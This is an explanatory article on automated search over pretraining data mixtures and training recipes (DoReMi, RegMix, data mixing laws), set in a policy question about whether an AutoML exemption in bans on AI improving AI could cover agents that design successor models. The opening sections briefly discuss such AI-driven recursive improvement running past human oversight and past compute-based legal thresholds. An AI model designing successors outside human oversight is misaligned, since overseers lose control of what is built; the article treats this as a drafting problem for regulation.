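# Automated Search over Data Mixtures and Training Recipes, and Whether an AutoML Exemption Would Shelter AI-Designed Successors

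## Data mixtures, training recipes and the idea of an AutoML exemption

Developers use automated search over data mixtures and training recipes to choose what text a large language model learns from and what settings it is trained with. A program tries many options on small models, and developers use the best options to train the large one. This is a form of automated machine learning (AutoML), which uses search to choose settings, architectures or pipelines. Much of AutoML is decades old, and most of it is routine engineering.

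Automated search over data mixtures and training recipes has become a policy matter because several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban or slow the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. A drafter who wants to leave ordinary engineering alone may add an AutoML exemption, a clause that excludes hyperparameter search or similar methods from the restrictions. How much this clause would permit depends on how the search works.

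### Pretraining and loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Most research on data mixtures concerns pretraining.

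Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of ten corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Loss describes the raw pretrained model. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

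Researchers normally measure loss on text held out of the training data, because a model can do well on its training text by memorizing it. Two loss figures are comparable only if they come from the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) could draw a trend across 13 OpenAI models because OpenAI had scored them all on one fixed set of its own code. Loss on that set fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The numbers would be different on novels or legal opinions, and two similar models might change places in the ranking. Anyone who uses loss to choose between training options therefore also influences what kind of model is favored when they pick the test text.

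### Domain weights and the rest of the recipe

Pretraining text comes from many domains, which are sources or kinds of text such as code, web pages or encyclopedia articles. A domain weight is the share of training passages sampled from one domain, and the data mixture is the set of all the domain weights. A weight of 0.2 on code means that about one training passage in five is code.

For years developers set these weights by intuition or simple rules, and many still do. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the common rules. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight. Proportional sampling weights each domain by its size. Temperature sampling lies between the two. It raises each domain's share of the corpus to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a corpus is 80 percent web pages, 15 percent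 code and 5 percent encyclopedia articles, the shares stay the same at T = 1 and become roughly 59, 26 and 15 percent at T = 2. Published multilingual models have mostly used values of T between 1.43 and 3.33.

The drawback of such shifts is repetition. If the training run is as long as the corpus, tripling the encyclopedia's share means training on the same articles about three times. *LinMix* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing mixture weights, notes that repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes.

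The mixture is one part of the training recipe, a term that covers everything developers choose before and during a run. Filtering of the data belongs to it, as do the order in which the data arrive, the architecture settings and the division of training into stages. So do several numerical settings. *RegMix-D* (2026), a study of mixtures that change in the course of training, gives a compact example:

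- the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes, was AdamW, a standard choice;
- the learning rate, which scales the size of each change, was 0.0004;
- weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters toward zero, was 0.1;
- the context length, the number of tokens in one training passage, was 2,048;
- the batch size, the number of passages the model processes between two changes, was 512.

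The study also retrained its target models on rival methods' mixtures under exactly these settings, so that any difference in the results would come from the mixture. Otherwise, a better mixture could score worse because it was trained with a poor learning rate.

### A problem within a problem

Finding the best mixture has a precise statement. Let there be n domains with weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the model's average loss on domain i. In the formulation that Chen and colleagues give, with slightly different symbols, there are two minimizations:

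θ(w) = the θ that minimizes w₁L₁(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

w* = the w that minimizes L_test(θ(w)), where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

The first line describes ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best predict text drawn from a given mixture. Real runs stop when the budget runs out, so they only come near the minimum. The second line describes the search, which finds the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on a chosen test set. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because the outer objective cannot be evaluated for any w until the inner problem has been solved for that w.

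The outer choice needs its own score, computed on text that the inner training has not used. Merging the two lines would take less compute, but a program that adjusted weights and parameters together to minimize the training loss would put all the weight on the domain with the lowest loss, because that minimizes the weighted sum in the first line for any given parameters. The corpus would end up as whatever text is easiest to predict, and the model would learn little else. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure for a setting that penalizes complicated models. If a program may choose the penalty while minimizing the training objective, it picks the smallest penalty allowed, whatever the data.

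Each candidate mixture needs its own training run, and doing this at full size is infeasible. In *DoReMi*, Xie gives Google's PaLM as an admittedly outdated example. Training this 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens occupied more than 6,000 of Google's specialized chips for two months, at an opportunity cost of around $10 million. Seventeen domains allow more than five million candidate mixtures, even if their weights vary only in steps of ten percentage points.

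To save compute, developers usually train a proxy model, a small model used only to learn which choices will suit a larger target model. In *RegMix-D*, a proxy run took 1,000 steps on a single graphics processor, and the target run took 25,000 steps on eight. DoReMi adjusts the mixture weights while training one small model, whereas RegMix predicts the best mixture from the results of many small runs. All such methods accept some error to save compute. Chen and colleagues note that a proxy only approximates the target's behavior, but the savings allow more frequent experiments.

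### The four parts of a search

Every search of this kind has four parts, and searches differ in who or what fills each one.

The search space is the set of options the search can try. For a data mixture, it is every list of non-negative weights that sum to one. For a fuller recipe, it may combine continuous quantities (the learning rate), whole numbers (the number of layers) and unordered choices (the optimizer). People decide how wide to make it, and that choice has large effects. In a 2015 experiment described by Franceschi and colleagues, Yogatama and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. It reached 91.56 percent accuracy, against 91.58 and 92.22 percent for two neural networks of a type that was then the state of the art. One reason it came so close was that the search covered how the program turned text into numbers, which other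 researchers had fixed in advance.

The proposer is the part of a search that determines what to try next. It can be a fixed list, a random number generator, a formula, a regression model fitted to earlier trials, or a language-model agent (a language model that runs code and uses the results to choose its next step).

The objective is the score the search uses to rank what it has tried. In mixture research this is usually held-out loss or accuracy on a set of tasks, but any measurable result can serve. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo by its win rate against a copy with baseline settings, and automated tuning raised that rate from 50 to 66.5 percent. The search required only the results of the games, not a formula connecting the settings to the wins.

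In the last step, developers apply the option that did best on small proxy models to the large target model, assuming that the ranking of the options stays much the same. A proxy's exact loss matters less than whether the better mixture for the proxy is also better for the target.

Little of this is specific to language models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) translates it term by term into the classical statistics of experiments on blends, where each ingredient is measured as a share of the whole. The proxy mixtures are the design points, the losses are the responses, and the fitted predictor is what statisticians call a response surface, from a method that dates from 1951.

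### Hyperparameter search and AutoML

A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not learn, and hyperparameter search automatically tries different values for such settings. Grid search tries every combination of values from a preset list, so the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of settings. Random search draws combinations from a fixed distribution. If only three settings matter and half the range of each is good, 23 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one combination with good values for all three, however many irrelevant settings there are. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one, balancing combinations that look good against regions it has barely explored.

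Domain weights are hyperparameters in this sense because ordinary training does not learn them. Read literally, an exemption for "hyperparameter search" would include the search for a data mixture.

"AutoML" is a looser term. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization, describes its aim as choosing hyperparameters automatically. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also includes architectures and training pipelines, and mentions AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system that extended the search to learning algorithms themselves. The same paper notes that in all these methods, the component that produces the revisions does not itself change. A Bayesian optimizer that has tuned a thousand models is the same optimizer it was at the start. This is a large part of why the field seems unthreatening, but the term "AutoML" does not require it.

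### The drafter's problem

Anyone drafting a ban on AI improving AI has to specify whether it covers automated search over data mixtures and training recipes, because broad wording could include it by default. *Article VIII* of one draft treaty, for instance, would restrict improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements raise capabilities or efficiency, as a better data mixture does. Tuning can also reasonably be counted as AI improving AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists automated hyperparameter tuning and automated search for network architectures among the weak loops of recursive improvement that are "arguably already at play". A ban that included such tuning could apply to a graduate student who runs a random search overnight.

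An exemption seems the obvious way to protect methods that are old and in daily use, since a search that picks learning rates from a list is hard to see as dangerous. But it is difficult to limit the exemption to such searches, because a search keeps the same basic structure when its proposer becomes far more capable. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls "autoresearch", in which an AI agent ran 700 training experiments over two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. When Karpathy applied the same changes to a larger, though still fairly small, model, its training sped up by 11 percent, according to the magazine. Like any tuning run, this one had a proposer, an objective and a transfer from a small model to a larger one.

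An agent of this kind need not stay within a list of values. If it can write new procedures or enlarge the search space, the search is open-ended. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) places agents that design and train their successors at the far end of the spectrum. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says developers must avoid running this cycle without human oversight. A successor model, one that developers intend to surpass the AI system that helped design it, would still come from running trials on small models, scoring them and transferring the results to full size. A company could describe that work as automated search over training settings, and the question for the drafter is whether an AutoML exemption would cover work described that way.

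## DoReMi: one small model adjusts the data weights

DoReMi, short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, was one of the first methods to learn a data mixture automatically. Xie and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University published it in 2023. It is a narrow search because it needs only two small training runs and its proposer is a short formula. It has three steps.

1. Developers train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default weights.
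2. They train a proxy model of the same size and design from scratch. During this run, the formula keeps raising the weights of the domains where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's. The average of the weights over the whole run becomes the new mixture.
3. They train the large target model in the ordinary way on text sampled from the new mixture.

Developers keep only the averaged weights from the first two steps and discard both small models.

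### Training for the worst domain

The second step adapts group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group of examples is doing worst. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a model can do well overall and still fail on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this failure with photographs of birds. Most waterbirds in their training set appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed one on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.0 percent of test photographs correctly, but only 63.7 percent in its worst group. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group to 91.4 percent, while average accuracy fell to 93.5 percent.

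In DoReMi, the groups are the domains. As before, let w stand for the domain weights, θ for the proxy's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on domain i. With θ_ref for the parameters of the finished reference model, the objective is

min over θ of max over w of: w₁[L₁(θ) − L₁(θ_ref)] + … + wₙ[Lₙ(θ) − Lₙ(θ_ref)]

where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1. Each bracket is an excess loss, the amount by which the proxy predicts a domain worse than the reference model does. A weighted average cannot be larger than its largest term, so the inner maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss. The outer minimum is the set of parameters that makes this highest excess loss as small as possible. Problems of this form are called minimax problems.

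DoReMi adjusts the domain weights and the proxy model's parameters in the same run. It shifts weight toward domains where the proxy is doing badly, which keeps the weight from all going to the easiest text.

Maximizing the raw loss would cause a different problem, because some text is hard for any model to predict. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), which adapts DoReMi to robot training, gives an example with two domains. Domain A is so noisy that no model can get below a loss of 0.90, which both the reference and the proxy have reached. On domain B, the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the proxy has a loss of 0.60. A rule based on raw loss would put all the weight on A, where nothing more can be learned. The excess loss is zero on A and 0.10 on B, so DoReMi's objective favors B.

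Experiments support this reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained 280-million-parameter models on mixtures chosen with several versions of the objective. Average loss across the domains was 2.32 with the dataset's default weights and 2.13 with DoReMi's. It was 2.62 with only the proxy's raw loss as the objective, and 4.18 when the search favored the domains where the reference model had the lowest loss. Neither simpler version beat the default weights on any domain. In the robot experiments of Sima and colleagues, removing the reference model lowered the success rate on the worst domain from 68.5 to 54.2 percent, even with 50 percent more search steps.

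### How the weights change

All weights start equal. At every step of the proxy's training, the program does the following:

1. It draws a batch of text in which every domain has the same expected share, whatever the current weights are.
2. For each domain i, it computes the clipped excess loss λᵢ, which is the average of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0) over the domain's tokens in the batch.
3. It multiplies each weight by an exponential factor: uᵢ = wᵢ · exp(ηλᵢ). The step size η controls how fast the weights move.
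4. It rescales the results to sum to one and smooths them: new wᵢ = (1 − c) · uᵢ / (u₁ + … + uₙ) + c/n.
5. It updates the proxy's parameters, multiplying each domain's loss by its new weight.

Xie and colleagues set η to 1 and c to 0.001 in all their experiments and did not tune either value extensively.

Line 2 clips each token's loss difference at zero because the group DRO update requires non-negative losses. Suppose a domain has two tokens, with proxy losses of 1.0 and 3.0 and reference losses of 2.0 and 2.5. The differences are −1.0 and 0.5, which average −0.25, so the proxy is better overall. After clipping, the differences are 0 and 0.5, and the domain's excess loss is 0.25. A domain can therefore gain weight because of the tokens on which the proxy does worse than the reference, even if the proxy does better on the rest.

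The update itself is easy to do by hand. Take three domains with weights of 1/3 each and excess losses of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. With a step size of 1, the exponential factors are about 1.350, 1.105 and 1.000, which sum to 3.455. Because the starting weights are equal, dividing each factor by this sum gives the new weights:

| Domain | Old weight | Excess loss | Factor | New weight before smoothing |
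|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.30 | 1.350 | 0.391 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.10 | 1.105 | 0.320 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.289 |

Domain B loses weight even though the proxy does worse than the reference on it, because its factor is below the average of the three. Smoothing then changes each weight by less than 0.0001. It keeps every weight above a minimum, here about 0.0003, because multiplication could never raise a weight that had fallen to zero.

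If the same excess losses persisted for ten steps, domain A's weight would reach about 0.84. In a real run, a higher weight also makes the proxy learn the domain faster, which reduces its excess loss and slows the rise. Xie and colleagues saw the weights move quickly at first and settle after about 50,000 of 200,000 steps. The final mixture averages the weights over the whole run, so it depends on the length of training as well as on the text. Domains that were heavily weighted only at the start would count for more in a shorter run.

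Nobody has proved that these averaged data weights are the best mixture for a language model. Sagawa and colleagues' convergence proof for group DRO covers averaged model parameters, and only for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one. Neural network losses are not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a small non-convex example in which no fixed set of weights would lead ordinary training to the robust solution. DoReMi discards the robust model and keeps only the weights, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

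### The 2023 results on The Pile

The main experiment used The Pile, an 800-gigabyte public dataset with 22 domains. Its creators had set the default weights by judgment. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the target had 8 billion, about 30 times as many. Xie and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the default mixture and another on DoReMi's, each for 200,000 steps, or roughly 105 billion tokens. They tested both on five tasks, four of them question-answering sets, with one worked example in each prompt. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

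Average accuracy rose from 20.0 to 26.6 percent, a gain of 6.5 percentage points before rounding. The model trained on DoReMi's mixture matched the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, which the paper reports as a 2.6-fold reduction in training. The two small runs used 8 percent of the compute of a full 8-billion-parameter run. With them included, the reduction is about 2.2-fold, which is still large for a change only in sampling shares.

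The new mixture was very different from the default. The table also includes the mixture found by a search with a larger, 1-billion-parameter proxy.

| Domain | Default weight (%) | 280M proxy (%) | 1B proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
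| GitHub code | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The 280-million-parameter proxy's mixture lowered loss on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their weight. Loss on scientific preprints fell from 1.64 to 1.38, although their weight had dropped by a factor of nearly 30. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions derived from Wikipedia, rose from 24.6 to 34.9 percent with less Wikipedia text in the mixture. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text also takes few because its token frequencies are close to what an untrained model already outputs. Extra training on the domains in between could then help everywhere. They also give a small mathematical example in which changing the weights improves every domain.

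### The GLaM dataset

The Pile's default weights were chosen by judgment, so a large gain over them could just mean that the defaults were poor. The GLaM dataset, which Google also used to train PaLM, allowed a harder comparison. Its developers had already tuned the weights on downstream tasks, and the evaluation included those tasks, which gave the tuned weights an advantage.

Xie and colleagues started from uniform weights and ran DoReMi repeatedly, training each new reference model on the mixture from the previous round. After one round, the 8-billion-parameter target model did about as well as one trained on uniform weights. After the second round, it matched the model trained on the tuned weights. The mixtures were also similar. DoReMi gave 51 percent to filtered web pages, 22 percent to conversations and 17 percent to books, while the tuned mixture gave them 42, 27 and 20 percent. A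 third round changed almost nothing.

DoReMi thus nearly matched the weights developers had tuned on the tasks, without using any task data. The paper suggests that the overall effect was smaller on GLaM than on The Pile because GLaM has fewer domains.

### The size of the proxy

A larger proxy might find a better mixture because it resembles the target more closely. Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile with four proxy sizes, using an 8-billion-parameter target each time.

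| Proxy used to set the weights | Average accuracy of the target (%) | Average loss of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 20.0 | 1.64 |
| 70M parameters | 21.1 | 1.53 |
| 150M parameters | 22.5 | 1.52 |
| 280M parameters | 26.6 | 1.40 |
| 1B parameters | 22.4 | 1.54 |

All four proxy sizes led to a better target model than the default weights did, but only one produced the headline gain of 6.5 points. The other three produced gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points.

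The authors suspect that group DRO works less well on larger models. Their 1-billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of that size on all 22 domains. But a separate 1-billion-parameter model, trained in the ordinary way with the proxy's domain weights, beat a model trained on the default mixture on 19 domains, so a poor language model can apparently still produce a good mixture. The 280-million and 1-billion-parameter proxies also favored different collections of web pages, which suggests to the authors that several quite different mixtures may be locally optimal.

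DoReMi also reports searches in which the proxy and target were the same size, at four sizes from 280 million to 1 billion parameters. This saves no compute, but it removes the need to transfer the weights to a larger model. On average, the targets reached the accuracy of the default mixture four times faster. The paper takes the difference between this speedup and the earlier 2.6 times as a rough indication of how much speedup is lost by using a small proxy, although the targets also differed in size.

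### How later work has used and replaced it

DoReMi has become a standard baseline and is available as ready-made software. In the *DataFlex* training framework (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users select it by naming it in a configuration file, along with the starting weights and an update schedule. Later tests have found smaller gains or none. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports that DoReMi's weights did worse than simple rules at 8 billion parameters, often because most of the weight went to one source.

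The method has also spread to robotics, where the domains are collections of demonstrations from different robots and tasks. *Re-Mix* (2024) uses the same combination of a reference model, group DRO and averaged domain weights, and likewise passes only those weights to the final model. Its small models are close to the final size, so the search takes a lot of compute. Sima and colleagues reduced the compute by using a proxy with 15 million trainable parameters, then applied the resulting domain weights to models of up to 7 billion parameters. For their 50-million-parameter model, average success on real robots rose from 68.4 percent with uniform weights to 76.2 percent, about the same as with their version of Re-Mix. They also added a term to the objective that rewards spreading the weight across domains. Without it, the weights collapsed onto one domain and success on the worst domain fell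 from 68.5 to 48.7 percent.

For language models, many developers have moved to other methods. In their survey, Chen and colleagues identify a structural weakness: the weights are specific to one proxy, one training setup and one list of domains, so changing any of these requires running the whole search again. This is a practical problem because datasets change throughout a project. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind the open Olmo models repeatedly added, removed, revised and split datasets.

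That team trains many small models, each on its own fixed mixture, and fits a regression to the results. *Olmix* notes that this approach is generally considered simpler to implement, and that earlier analysis had found DoReMi's kind of update rule suboptimal. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) took this approach with 30-million-parameter proxy models, and could add late-arriving documents without repeating the whole search. RegMix, which its developers compared directly with DoReMi, is a method of the same kind. Some teams use an even simpler procedure. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of that Japanese model chose their sampling weights by comparing candidate mixtures in a series of small runs.

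### What the formula decided and what people decided

DoReMi automated one decision, the share of each domain in the training data. Separate code proposes these weights by applying an exponential update based on the proxy model's losses. The proxy is a neural network, but it does not plan, and it cannot choose an experiment, change the formula or add a new source of text.

People made all the other decisions. Xie and colleagues grouped the text into domains by its source. They expect that finer domains could bring larger gains, but warn that with very fine ones the search could put all its weight on a few bad examples. They also chose worst-case excess loss as the objective, which gives a small collection of philosophy papers the same importance as a huge collection of web pages. They fixed the architecture, the step size, the smoothing and the length of the runs, and decided whether to train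 the 8-billion-parameter model.

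## RegMix: many small runs predict the best mixture

RegMix treats the choice of a data mixture as a prediction problem. In place of DoReMi's single proxy run, it uses hundreds of much smaller models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *RegMix*:

1. A program draws several hundred random mixtures.
2. Developers train one tiny model on each mixture and measure its loss on a chosen test text.
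3. They fit a regression, with the domain weights as inputs and the loss as the output.
4. The regression predicts the loss of a very large number of untried mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds of processor time.
5. Developers average the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and train the target model on the result. Averaging reduces the risk of picking a single mixture that the regression has overrated.

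The paper illustrates this with three domains and the loss on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The first three rows show results from tiny models, and the last gives the mixture that the regression predicts to be best.

| Hacker News (%) | GitHub code (%) | PhilPapers (%) | Loss on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 5.46 |
| 87.7 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 5.57 |
| 24.4 | 1.4 | 74.2 | 6.07 |
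| 22.8 | 67.0 | 10.2 | 5.34 (predicted) |

A loss above 5 is very poor, but the tiny models' losses only need to rank the mixtures in the same order as large models' losses would. Liu and colleagues assume that the order stays the same, and they call this rank invariance.

### Sampling and regression

The main experiment used 17 of The Pile's 22 domains because copyright problems had made the other five unavailable. Liu and colleagues drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of shares that sum to one. They centered the distribution on each domain's actual share of the tokens and varied its spread, so some mixtures were very lopsided and others more even. Basing the draws on the supply of text also kept very small domains from getting weights so large that a long training run would have to repeat their text many times.

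They compared two regressions. The first is linear:

predicted loss = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the domain weights, and the program fits the coefficients ω by ridge regression, which penalizes large values. A linear formula can rank mixtures, but it is a poor guide to the best blend because its lowest value over all possible mixtures always occurs with all the weight on one domain.

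The second regression, LightGBM, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree splits the mixtures at thresholds, such as a web share above 60 percent, and corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. LightGBM can therefore model domains that help only up to a point or only in combination with another domain. Liu and colleagues used it to choose the final mixture.

### Web-text loss as the objective

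To decide which loss to minimize, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures. They then compared each model's loss on the various domains with its scores on 13 tasks, mostly everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Loss on Pile-CC, the general web pages in The Pile, had the strongest correlation with most of the tasks. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, the correlation was close to perfect. Liu and colleagues had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide, since many of the tasks draw on Wikipedia text. They suggest that loss on Pile-CC is a good guide because web pages cover so many topics.

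RegMix therefore uses loss on held-out Pile-CC text as its objective. This objective suits the tasks used in the correlations, which excluded MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because models of this size did little better than guessing on the first and solved almost none of the second.

### The main experiment

Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each and fitted both regressions to the results. They then tested the predictions on mixtures not used in the fitting, including mixtures used to train much larger models. They scored the predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

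| Models in the test | Unseen mixtures | Linear regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M parameters, 1B tokens | 256 | 0.901 | 0.985 |
| 60M parameters, 1B tokens | 256 | 0.893 | 0.986 |
| 1B parameters, 25B tokens | 64 | 0.880 | 0.971 |

The correlation fell only slightly for models 1,000 times larger and trained 25 times longer. At 1 billion parameters, the mixture RegMix predicted to be best gave a lower loss than any of the 64 others.

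For a fixed compute budget, many short runs gave more accurate predictions than fewer long ones. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each worked better than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each. The method also worked when the data was divided more finely. With 100 websites as domains and 1,000 tiny models, LightGBM's correlation was 0.988 for models with 60 million parameters.

### Comparison with human choice and DoReMi

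The next test compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on mixtures from different sources. Scores are averages over 14 tasks, and the last column gives the paper's estimate of the compute needed to find each mixture.

| Mixture | Average score | Operations to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice (The Pile's default weights) | 45.1 | 0 |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Web pages only | 46.8 | 0 |
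| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

RegMix had the highest average score and the best score on seven of the 14 tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens, and RegMix's mixture beat the human-selected one on most tasks.

The comparison with DoReMi is less even. Liu and colleagues rescaled DoReMi's published weights to the 17 available domains instead of rerunning it, which they acknowledge may have put it at a disadvantage. DoReMi was also designed to do well on every domain, whereas RegMix targeted the one loss already known to correlate with performance on these tasks.

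The web-only mixture is the more informative comparison, which Liu and colleagues included as a human guess that training on web pages would give low loss on web pages. It needed no search and gained 1.7 points over the default weights, compared with 2.2 for RegMix. In a second evaluation, which averaged five runs, web pages alone scored 41.2 and RegMix 41.5, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognizing that web text matters for these tasks, and the regression added a little more. RegMix also had an advantage when all Pile-CC text was removed from the training data, which ruled out the web-only mixture. Its mixture of the remaining domains still gave a lower loss on Pile-CC than the human and DoReMi mixtures did.

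RegMix's mixture was 87 percent web pages, 6.4 percent chat logs from Ubuntu support channels and 2.4 percent medical abstracts, with very little of anything else. Few people would have thought to include the chat logs. But quite different mixtures can do about equally well. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) tested a mixture with 59 percent web pages and 31 percent Wikipedia, compared with 2 percent Wikipedia in RegMix's. With 1-billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens, the new mixture scored 48.50 and RegMix's scored 48.22.

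### The compute account

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations in a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. For RegMix's main experiment, the rule gives:

- one small run: 6 × 10⁶ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁵ operations;
- all 512 small runs: about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations;
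- the target run: 6 × 10⁹ × (25 × 10⁹) = 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

The search therefore costs about 2 percent as much as the target run, which agrees with the paper's own estimate.

This estimate depends on how one counts parameters. Liu and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that link a model's internal numbers to the tokens in its vocabulary. In the "1-million-parameter" model, one such table has about 12.9 million entries, 256 for each of 50,432 tokens. The model uses the whole table at every position to compute the probabilities of the next token. Counting this table raises the search to about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations and the target run to about 1.7 × 10²⁰, so the search takes about a quarter as much compute as the target run. The tenfold saving over DoReMi would also mostly disappear, because the table adds proportionally much less to DoReMi's 280-million-parameter model. However,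 the compute needed for the search does not grow with the target. Even with the table included, the search would take about 1 percent of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

On either count, every run in the search is far below any legal compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to frontier models above 10²⁶. Without the table, one small run uses less than a billionth of the European threshold. Even with the table, all 512 runs together use less than 1/200,000 of it. A law based only on the size of training runs would therefore not cover a search of this kind, whatever model the search was for.

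### Data mixing laws: a formula for the loss

LightGBM can fit almost any pattern, but its trees do not amount to a formula that a person could read. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, replaced the general regression with an explicit formula. For domain weights r₁ to rₙ, the predicted loss on domain i is

Lᵢ(r) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₙrₙ)

The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. Each tᵢⱼ describes how training on domain j affects loss on domain i, and a negative value means that it lowers that loss. For a test set that covers several domains, the predicted loss is the weighted average of the per-domain predictions.

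Suppose that c = 1.5 and k = 1 for the loss on code, that t = −2 for training on code, and that the other domains have no effect. A code share of 10 percent gives a loss of 1.5 + e^(−0.2), or about 2.32. Raising the share to 30 percent lowers the loss to 2.05, and raising it again to 50 percent lowers it to 1.87, so adding code has diminishing returns.

Ye and colleagues found the formula by experiment. In mixtures of code and web pages, they subtracted a constant from the loss and found that the logarithm of the result fell linearly as a domain's share rose. They then tried four ways of extending this pattern to three domains, fitting each to 24 mixtures and checking it on eight others. Two predicted well, and they kept the one with fewer coefficients.

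RegMix applies the small models' best mixture directly to the large model, but Ye and colleagues note that the ranking of mixtures can change with scale. They therefore trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss first to longer training and then to a larger model, and they fitted the formula to these extrapolated losses. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture for 100 billion tokens reached the default mixture's final loss after 73 percent of the steps. Training on the default mixture would have taken an estimated 48 percent more steps to match the final loss of the model trained on the chosen mixture. That model also had a lower loss than models trained on DoReMi's mixtures.

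Each small model trained on 30 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb the search behind this extrapolation took about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, more than five times as many as the target run. The search would save compute only if the target run were much larger or developers reused the results.

### One expert model for each domain

Two methods avoid training a model on every candidate mixture. Both start with one model per domain, called an expert, and blend the experts' predictions to approximate a model trained on the mixture. If expert i gives the correct next token probability pᵢ, a blend with weights w₁ to wₙ assigns it w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. Chen and colleagues write in their survey that this approximation holds under idealized conditions. Blending turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary optimization problem, because evaluating a new mixture no longer requires a training run.

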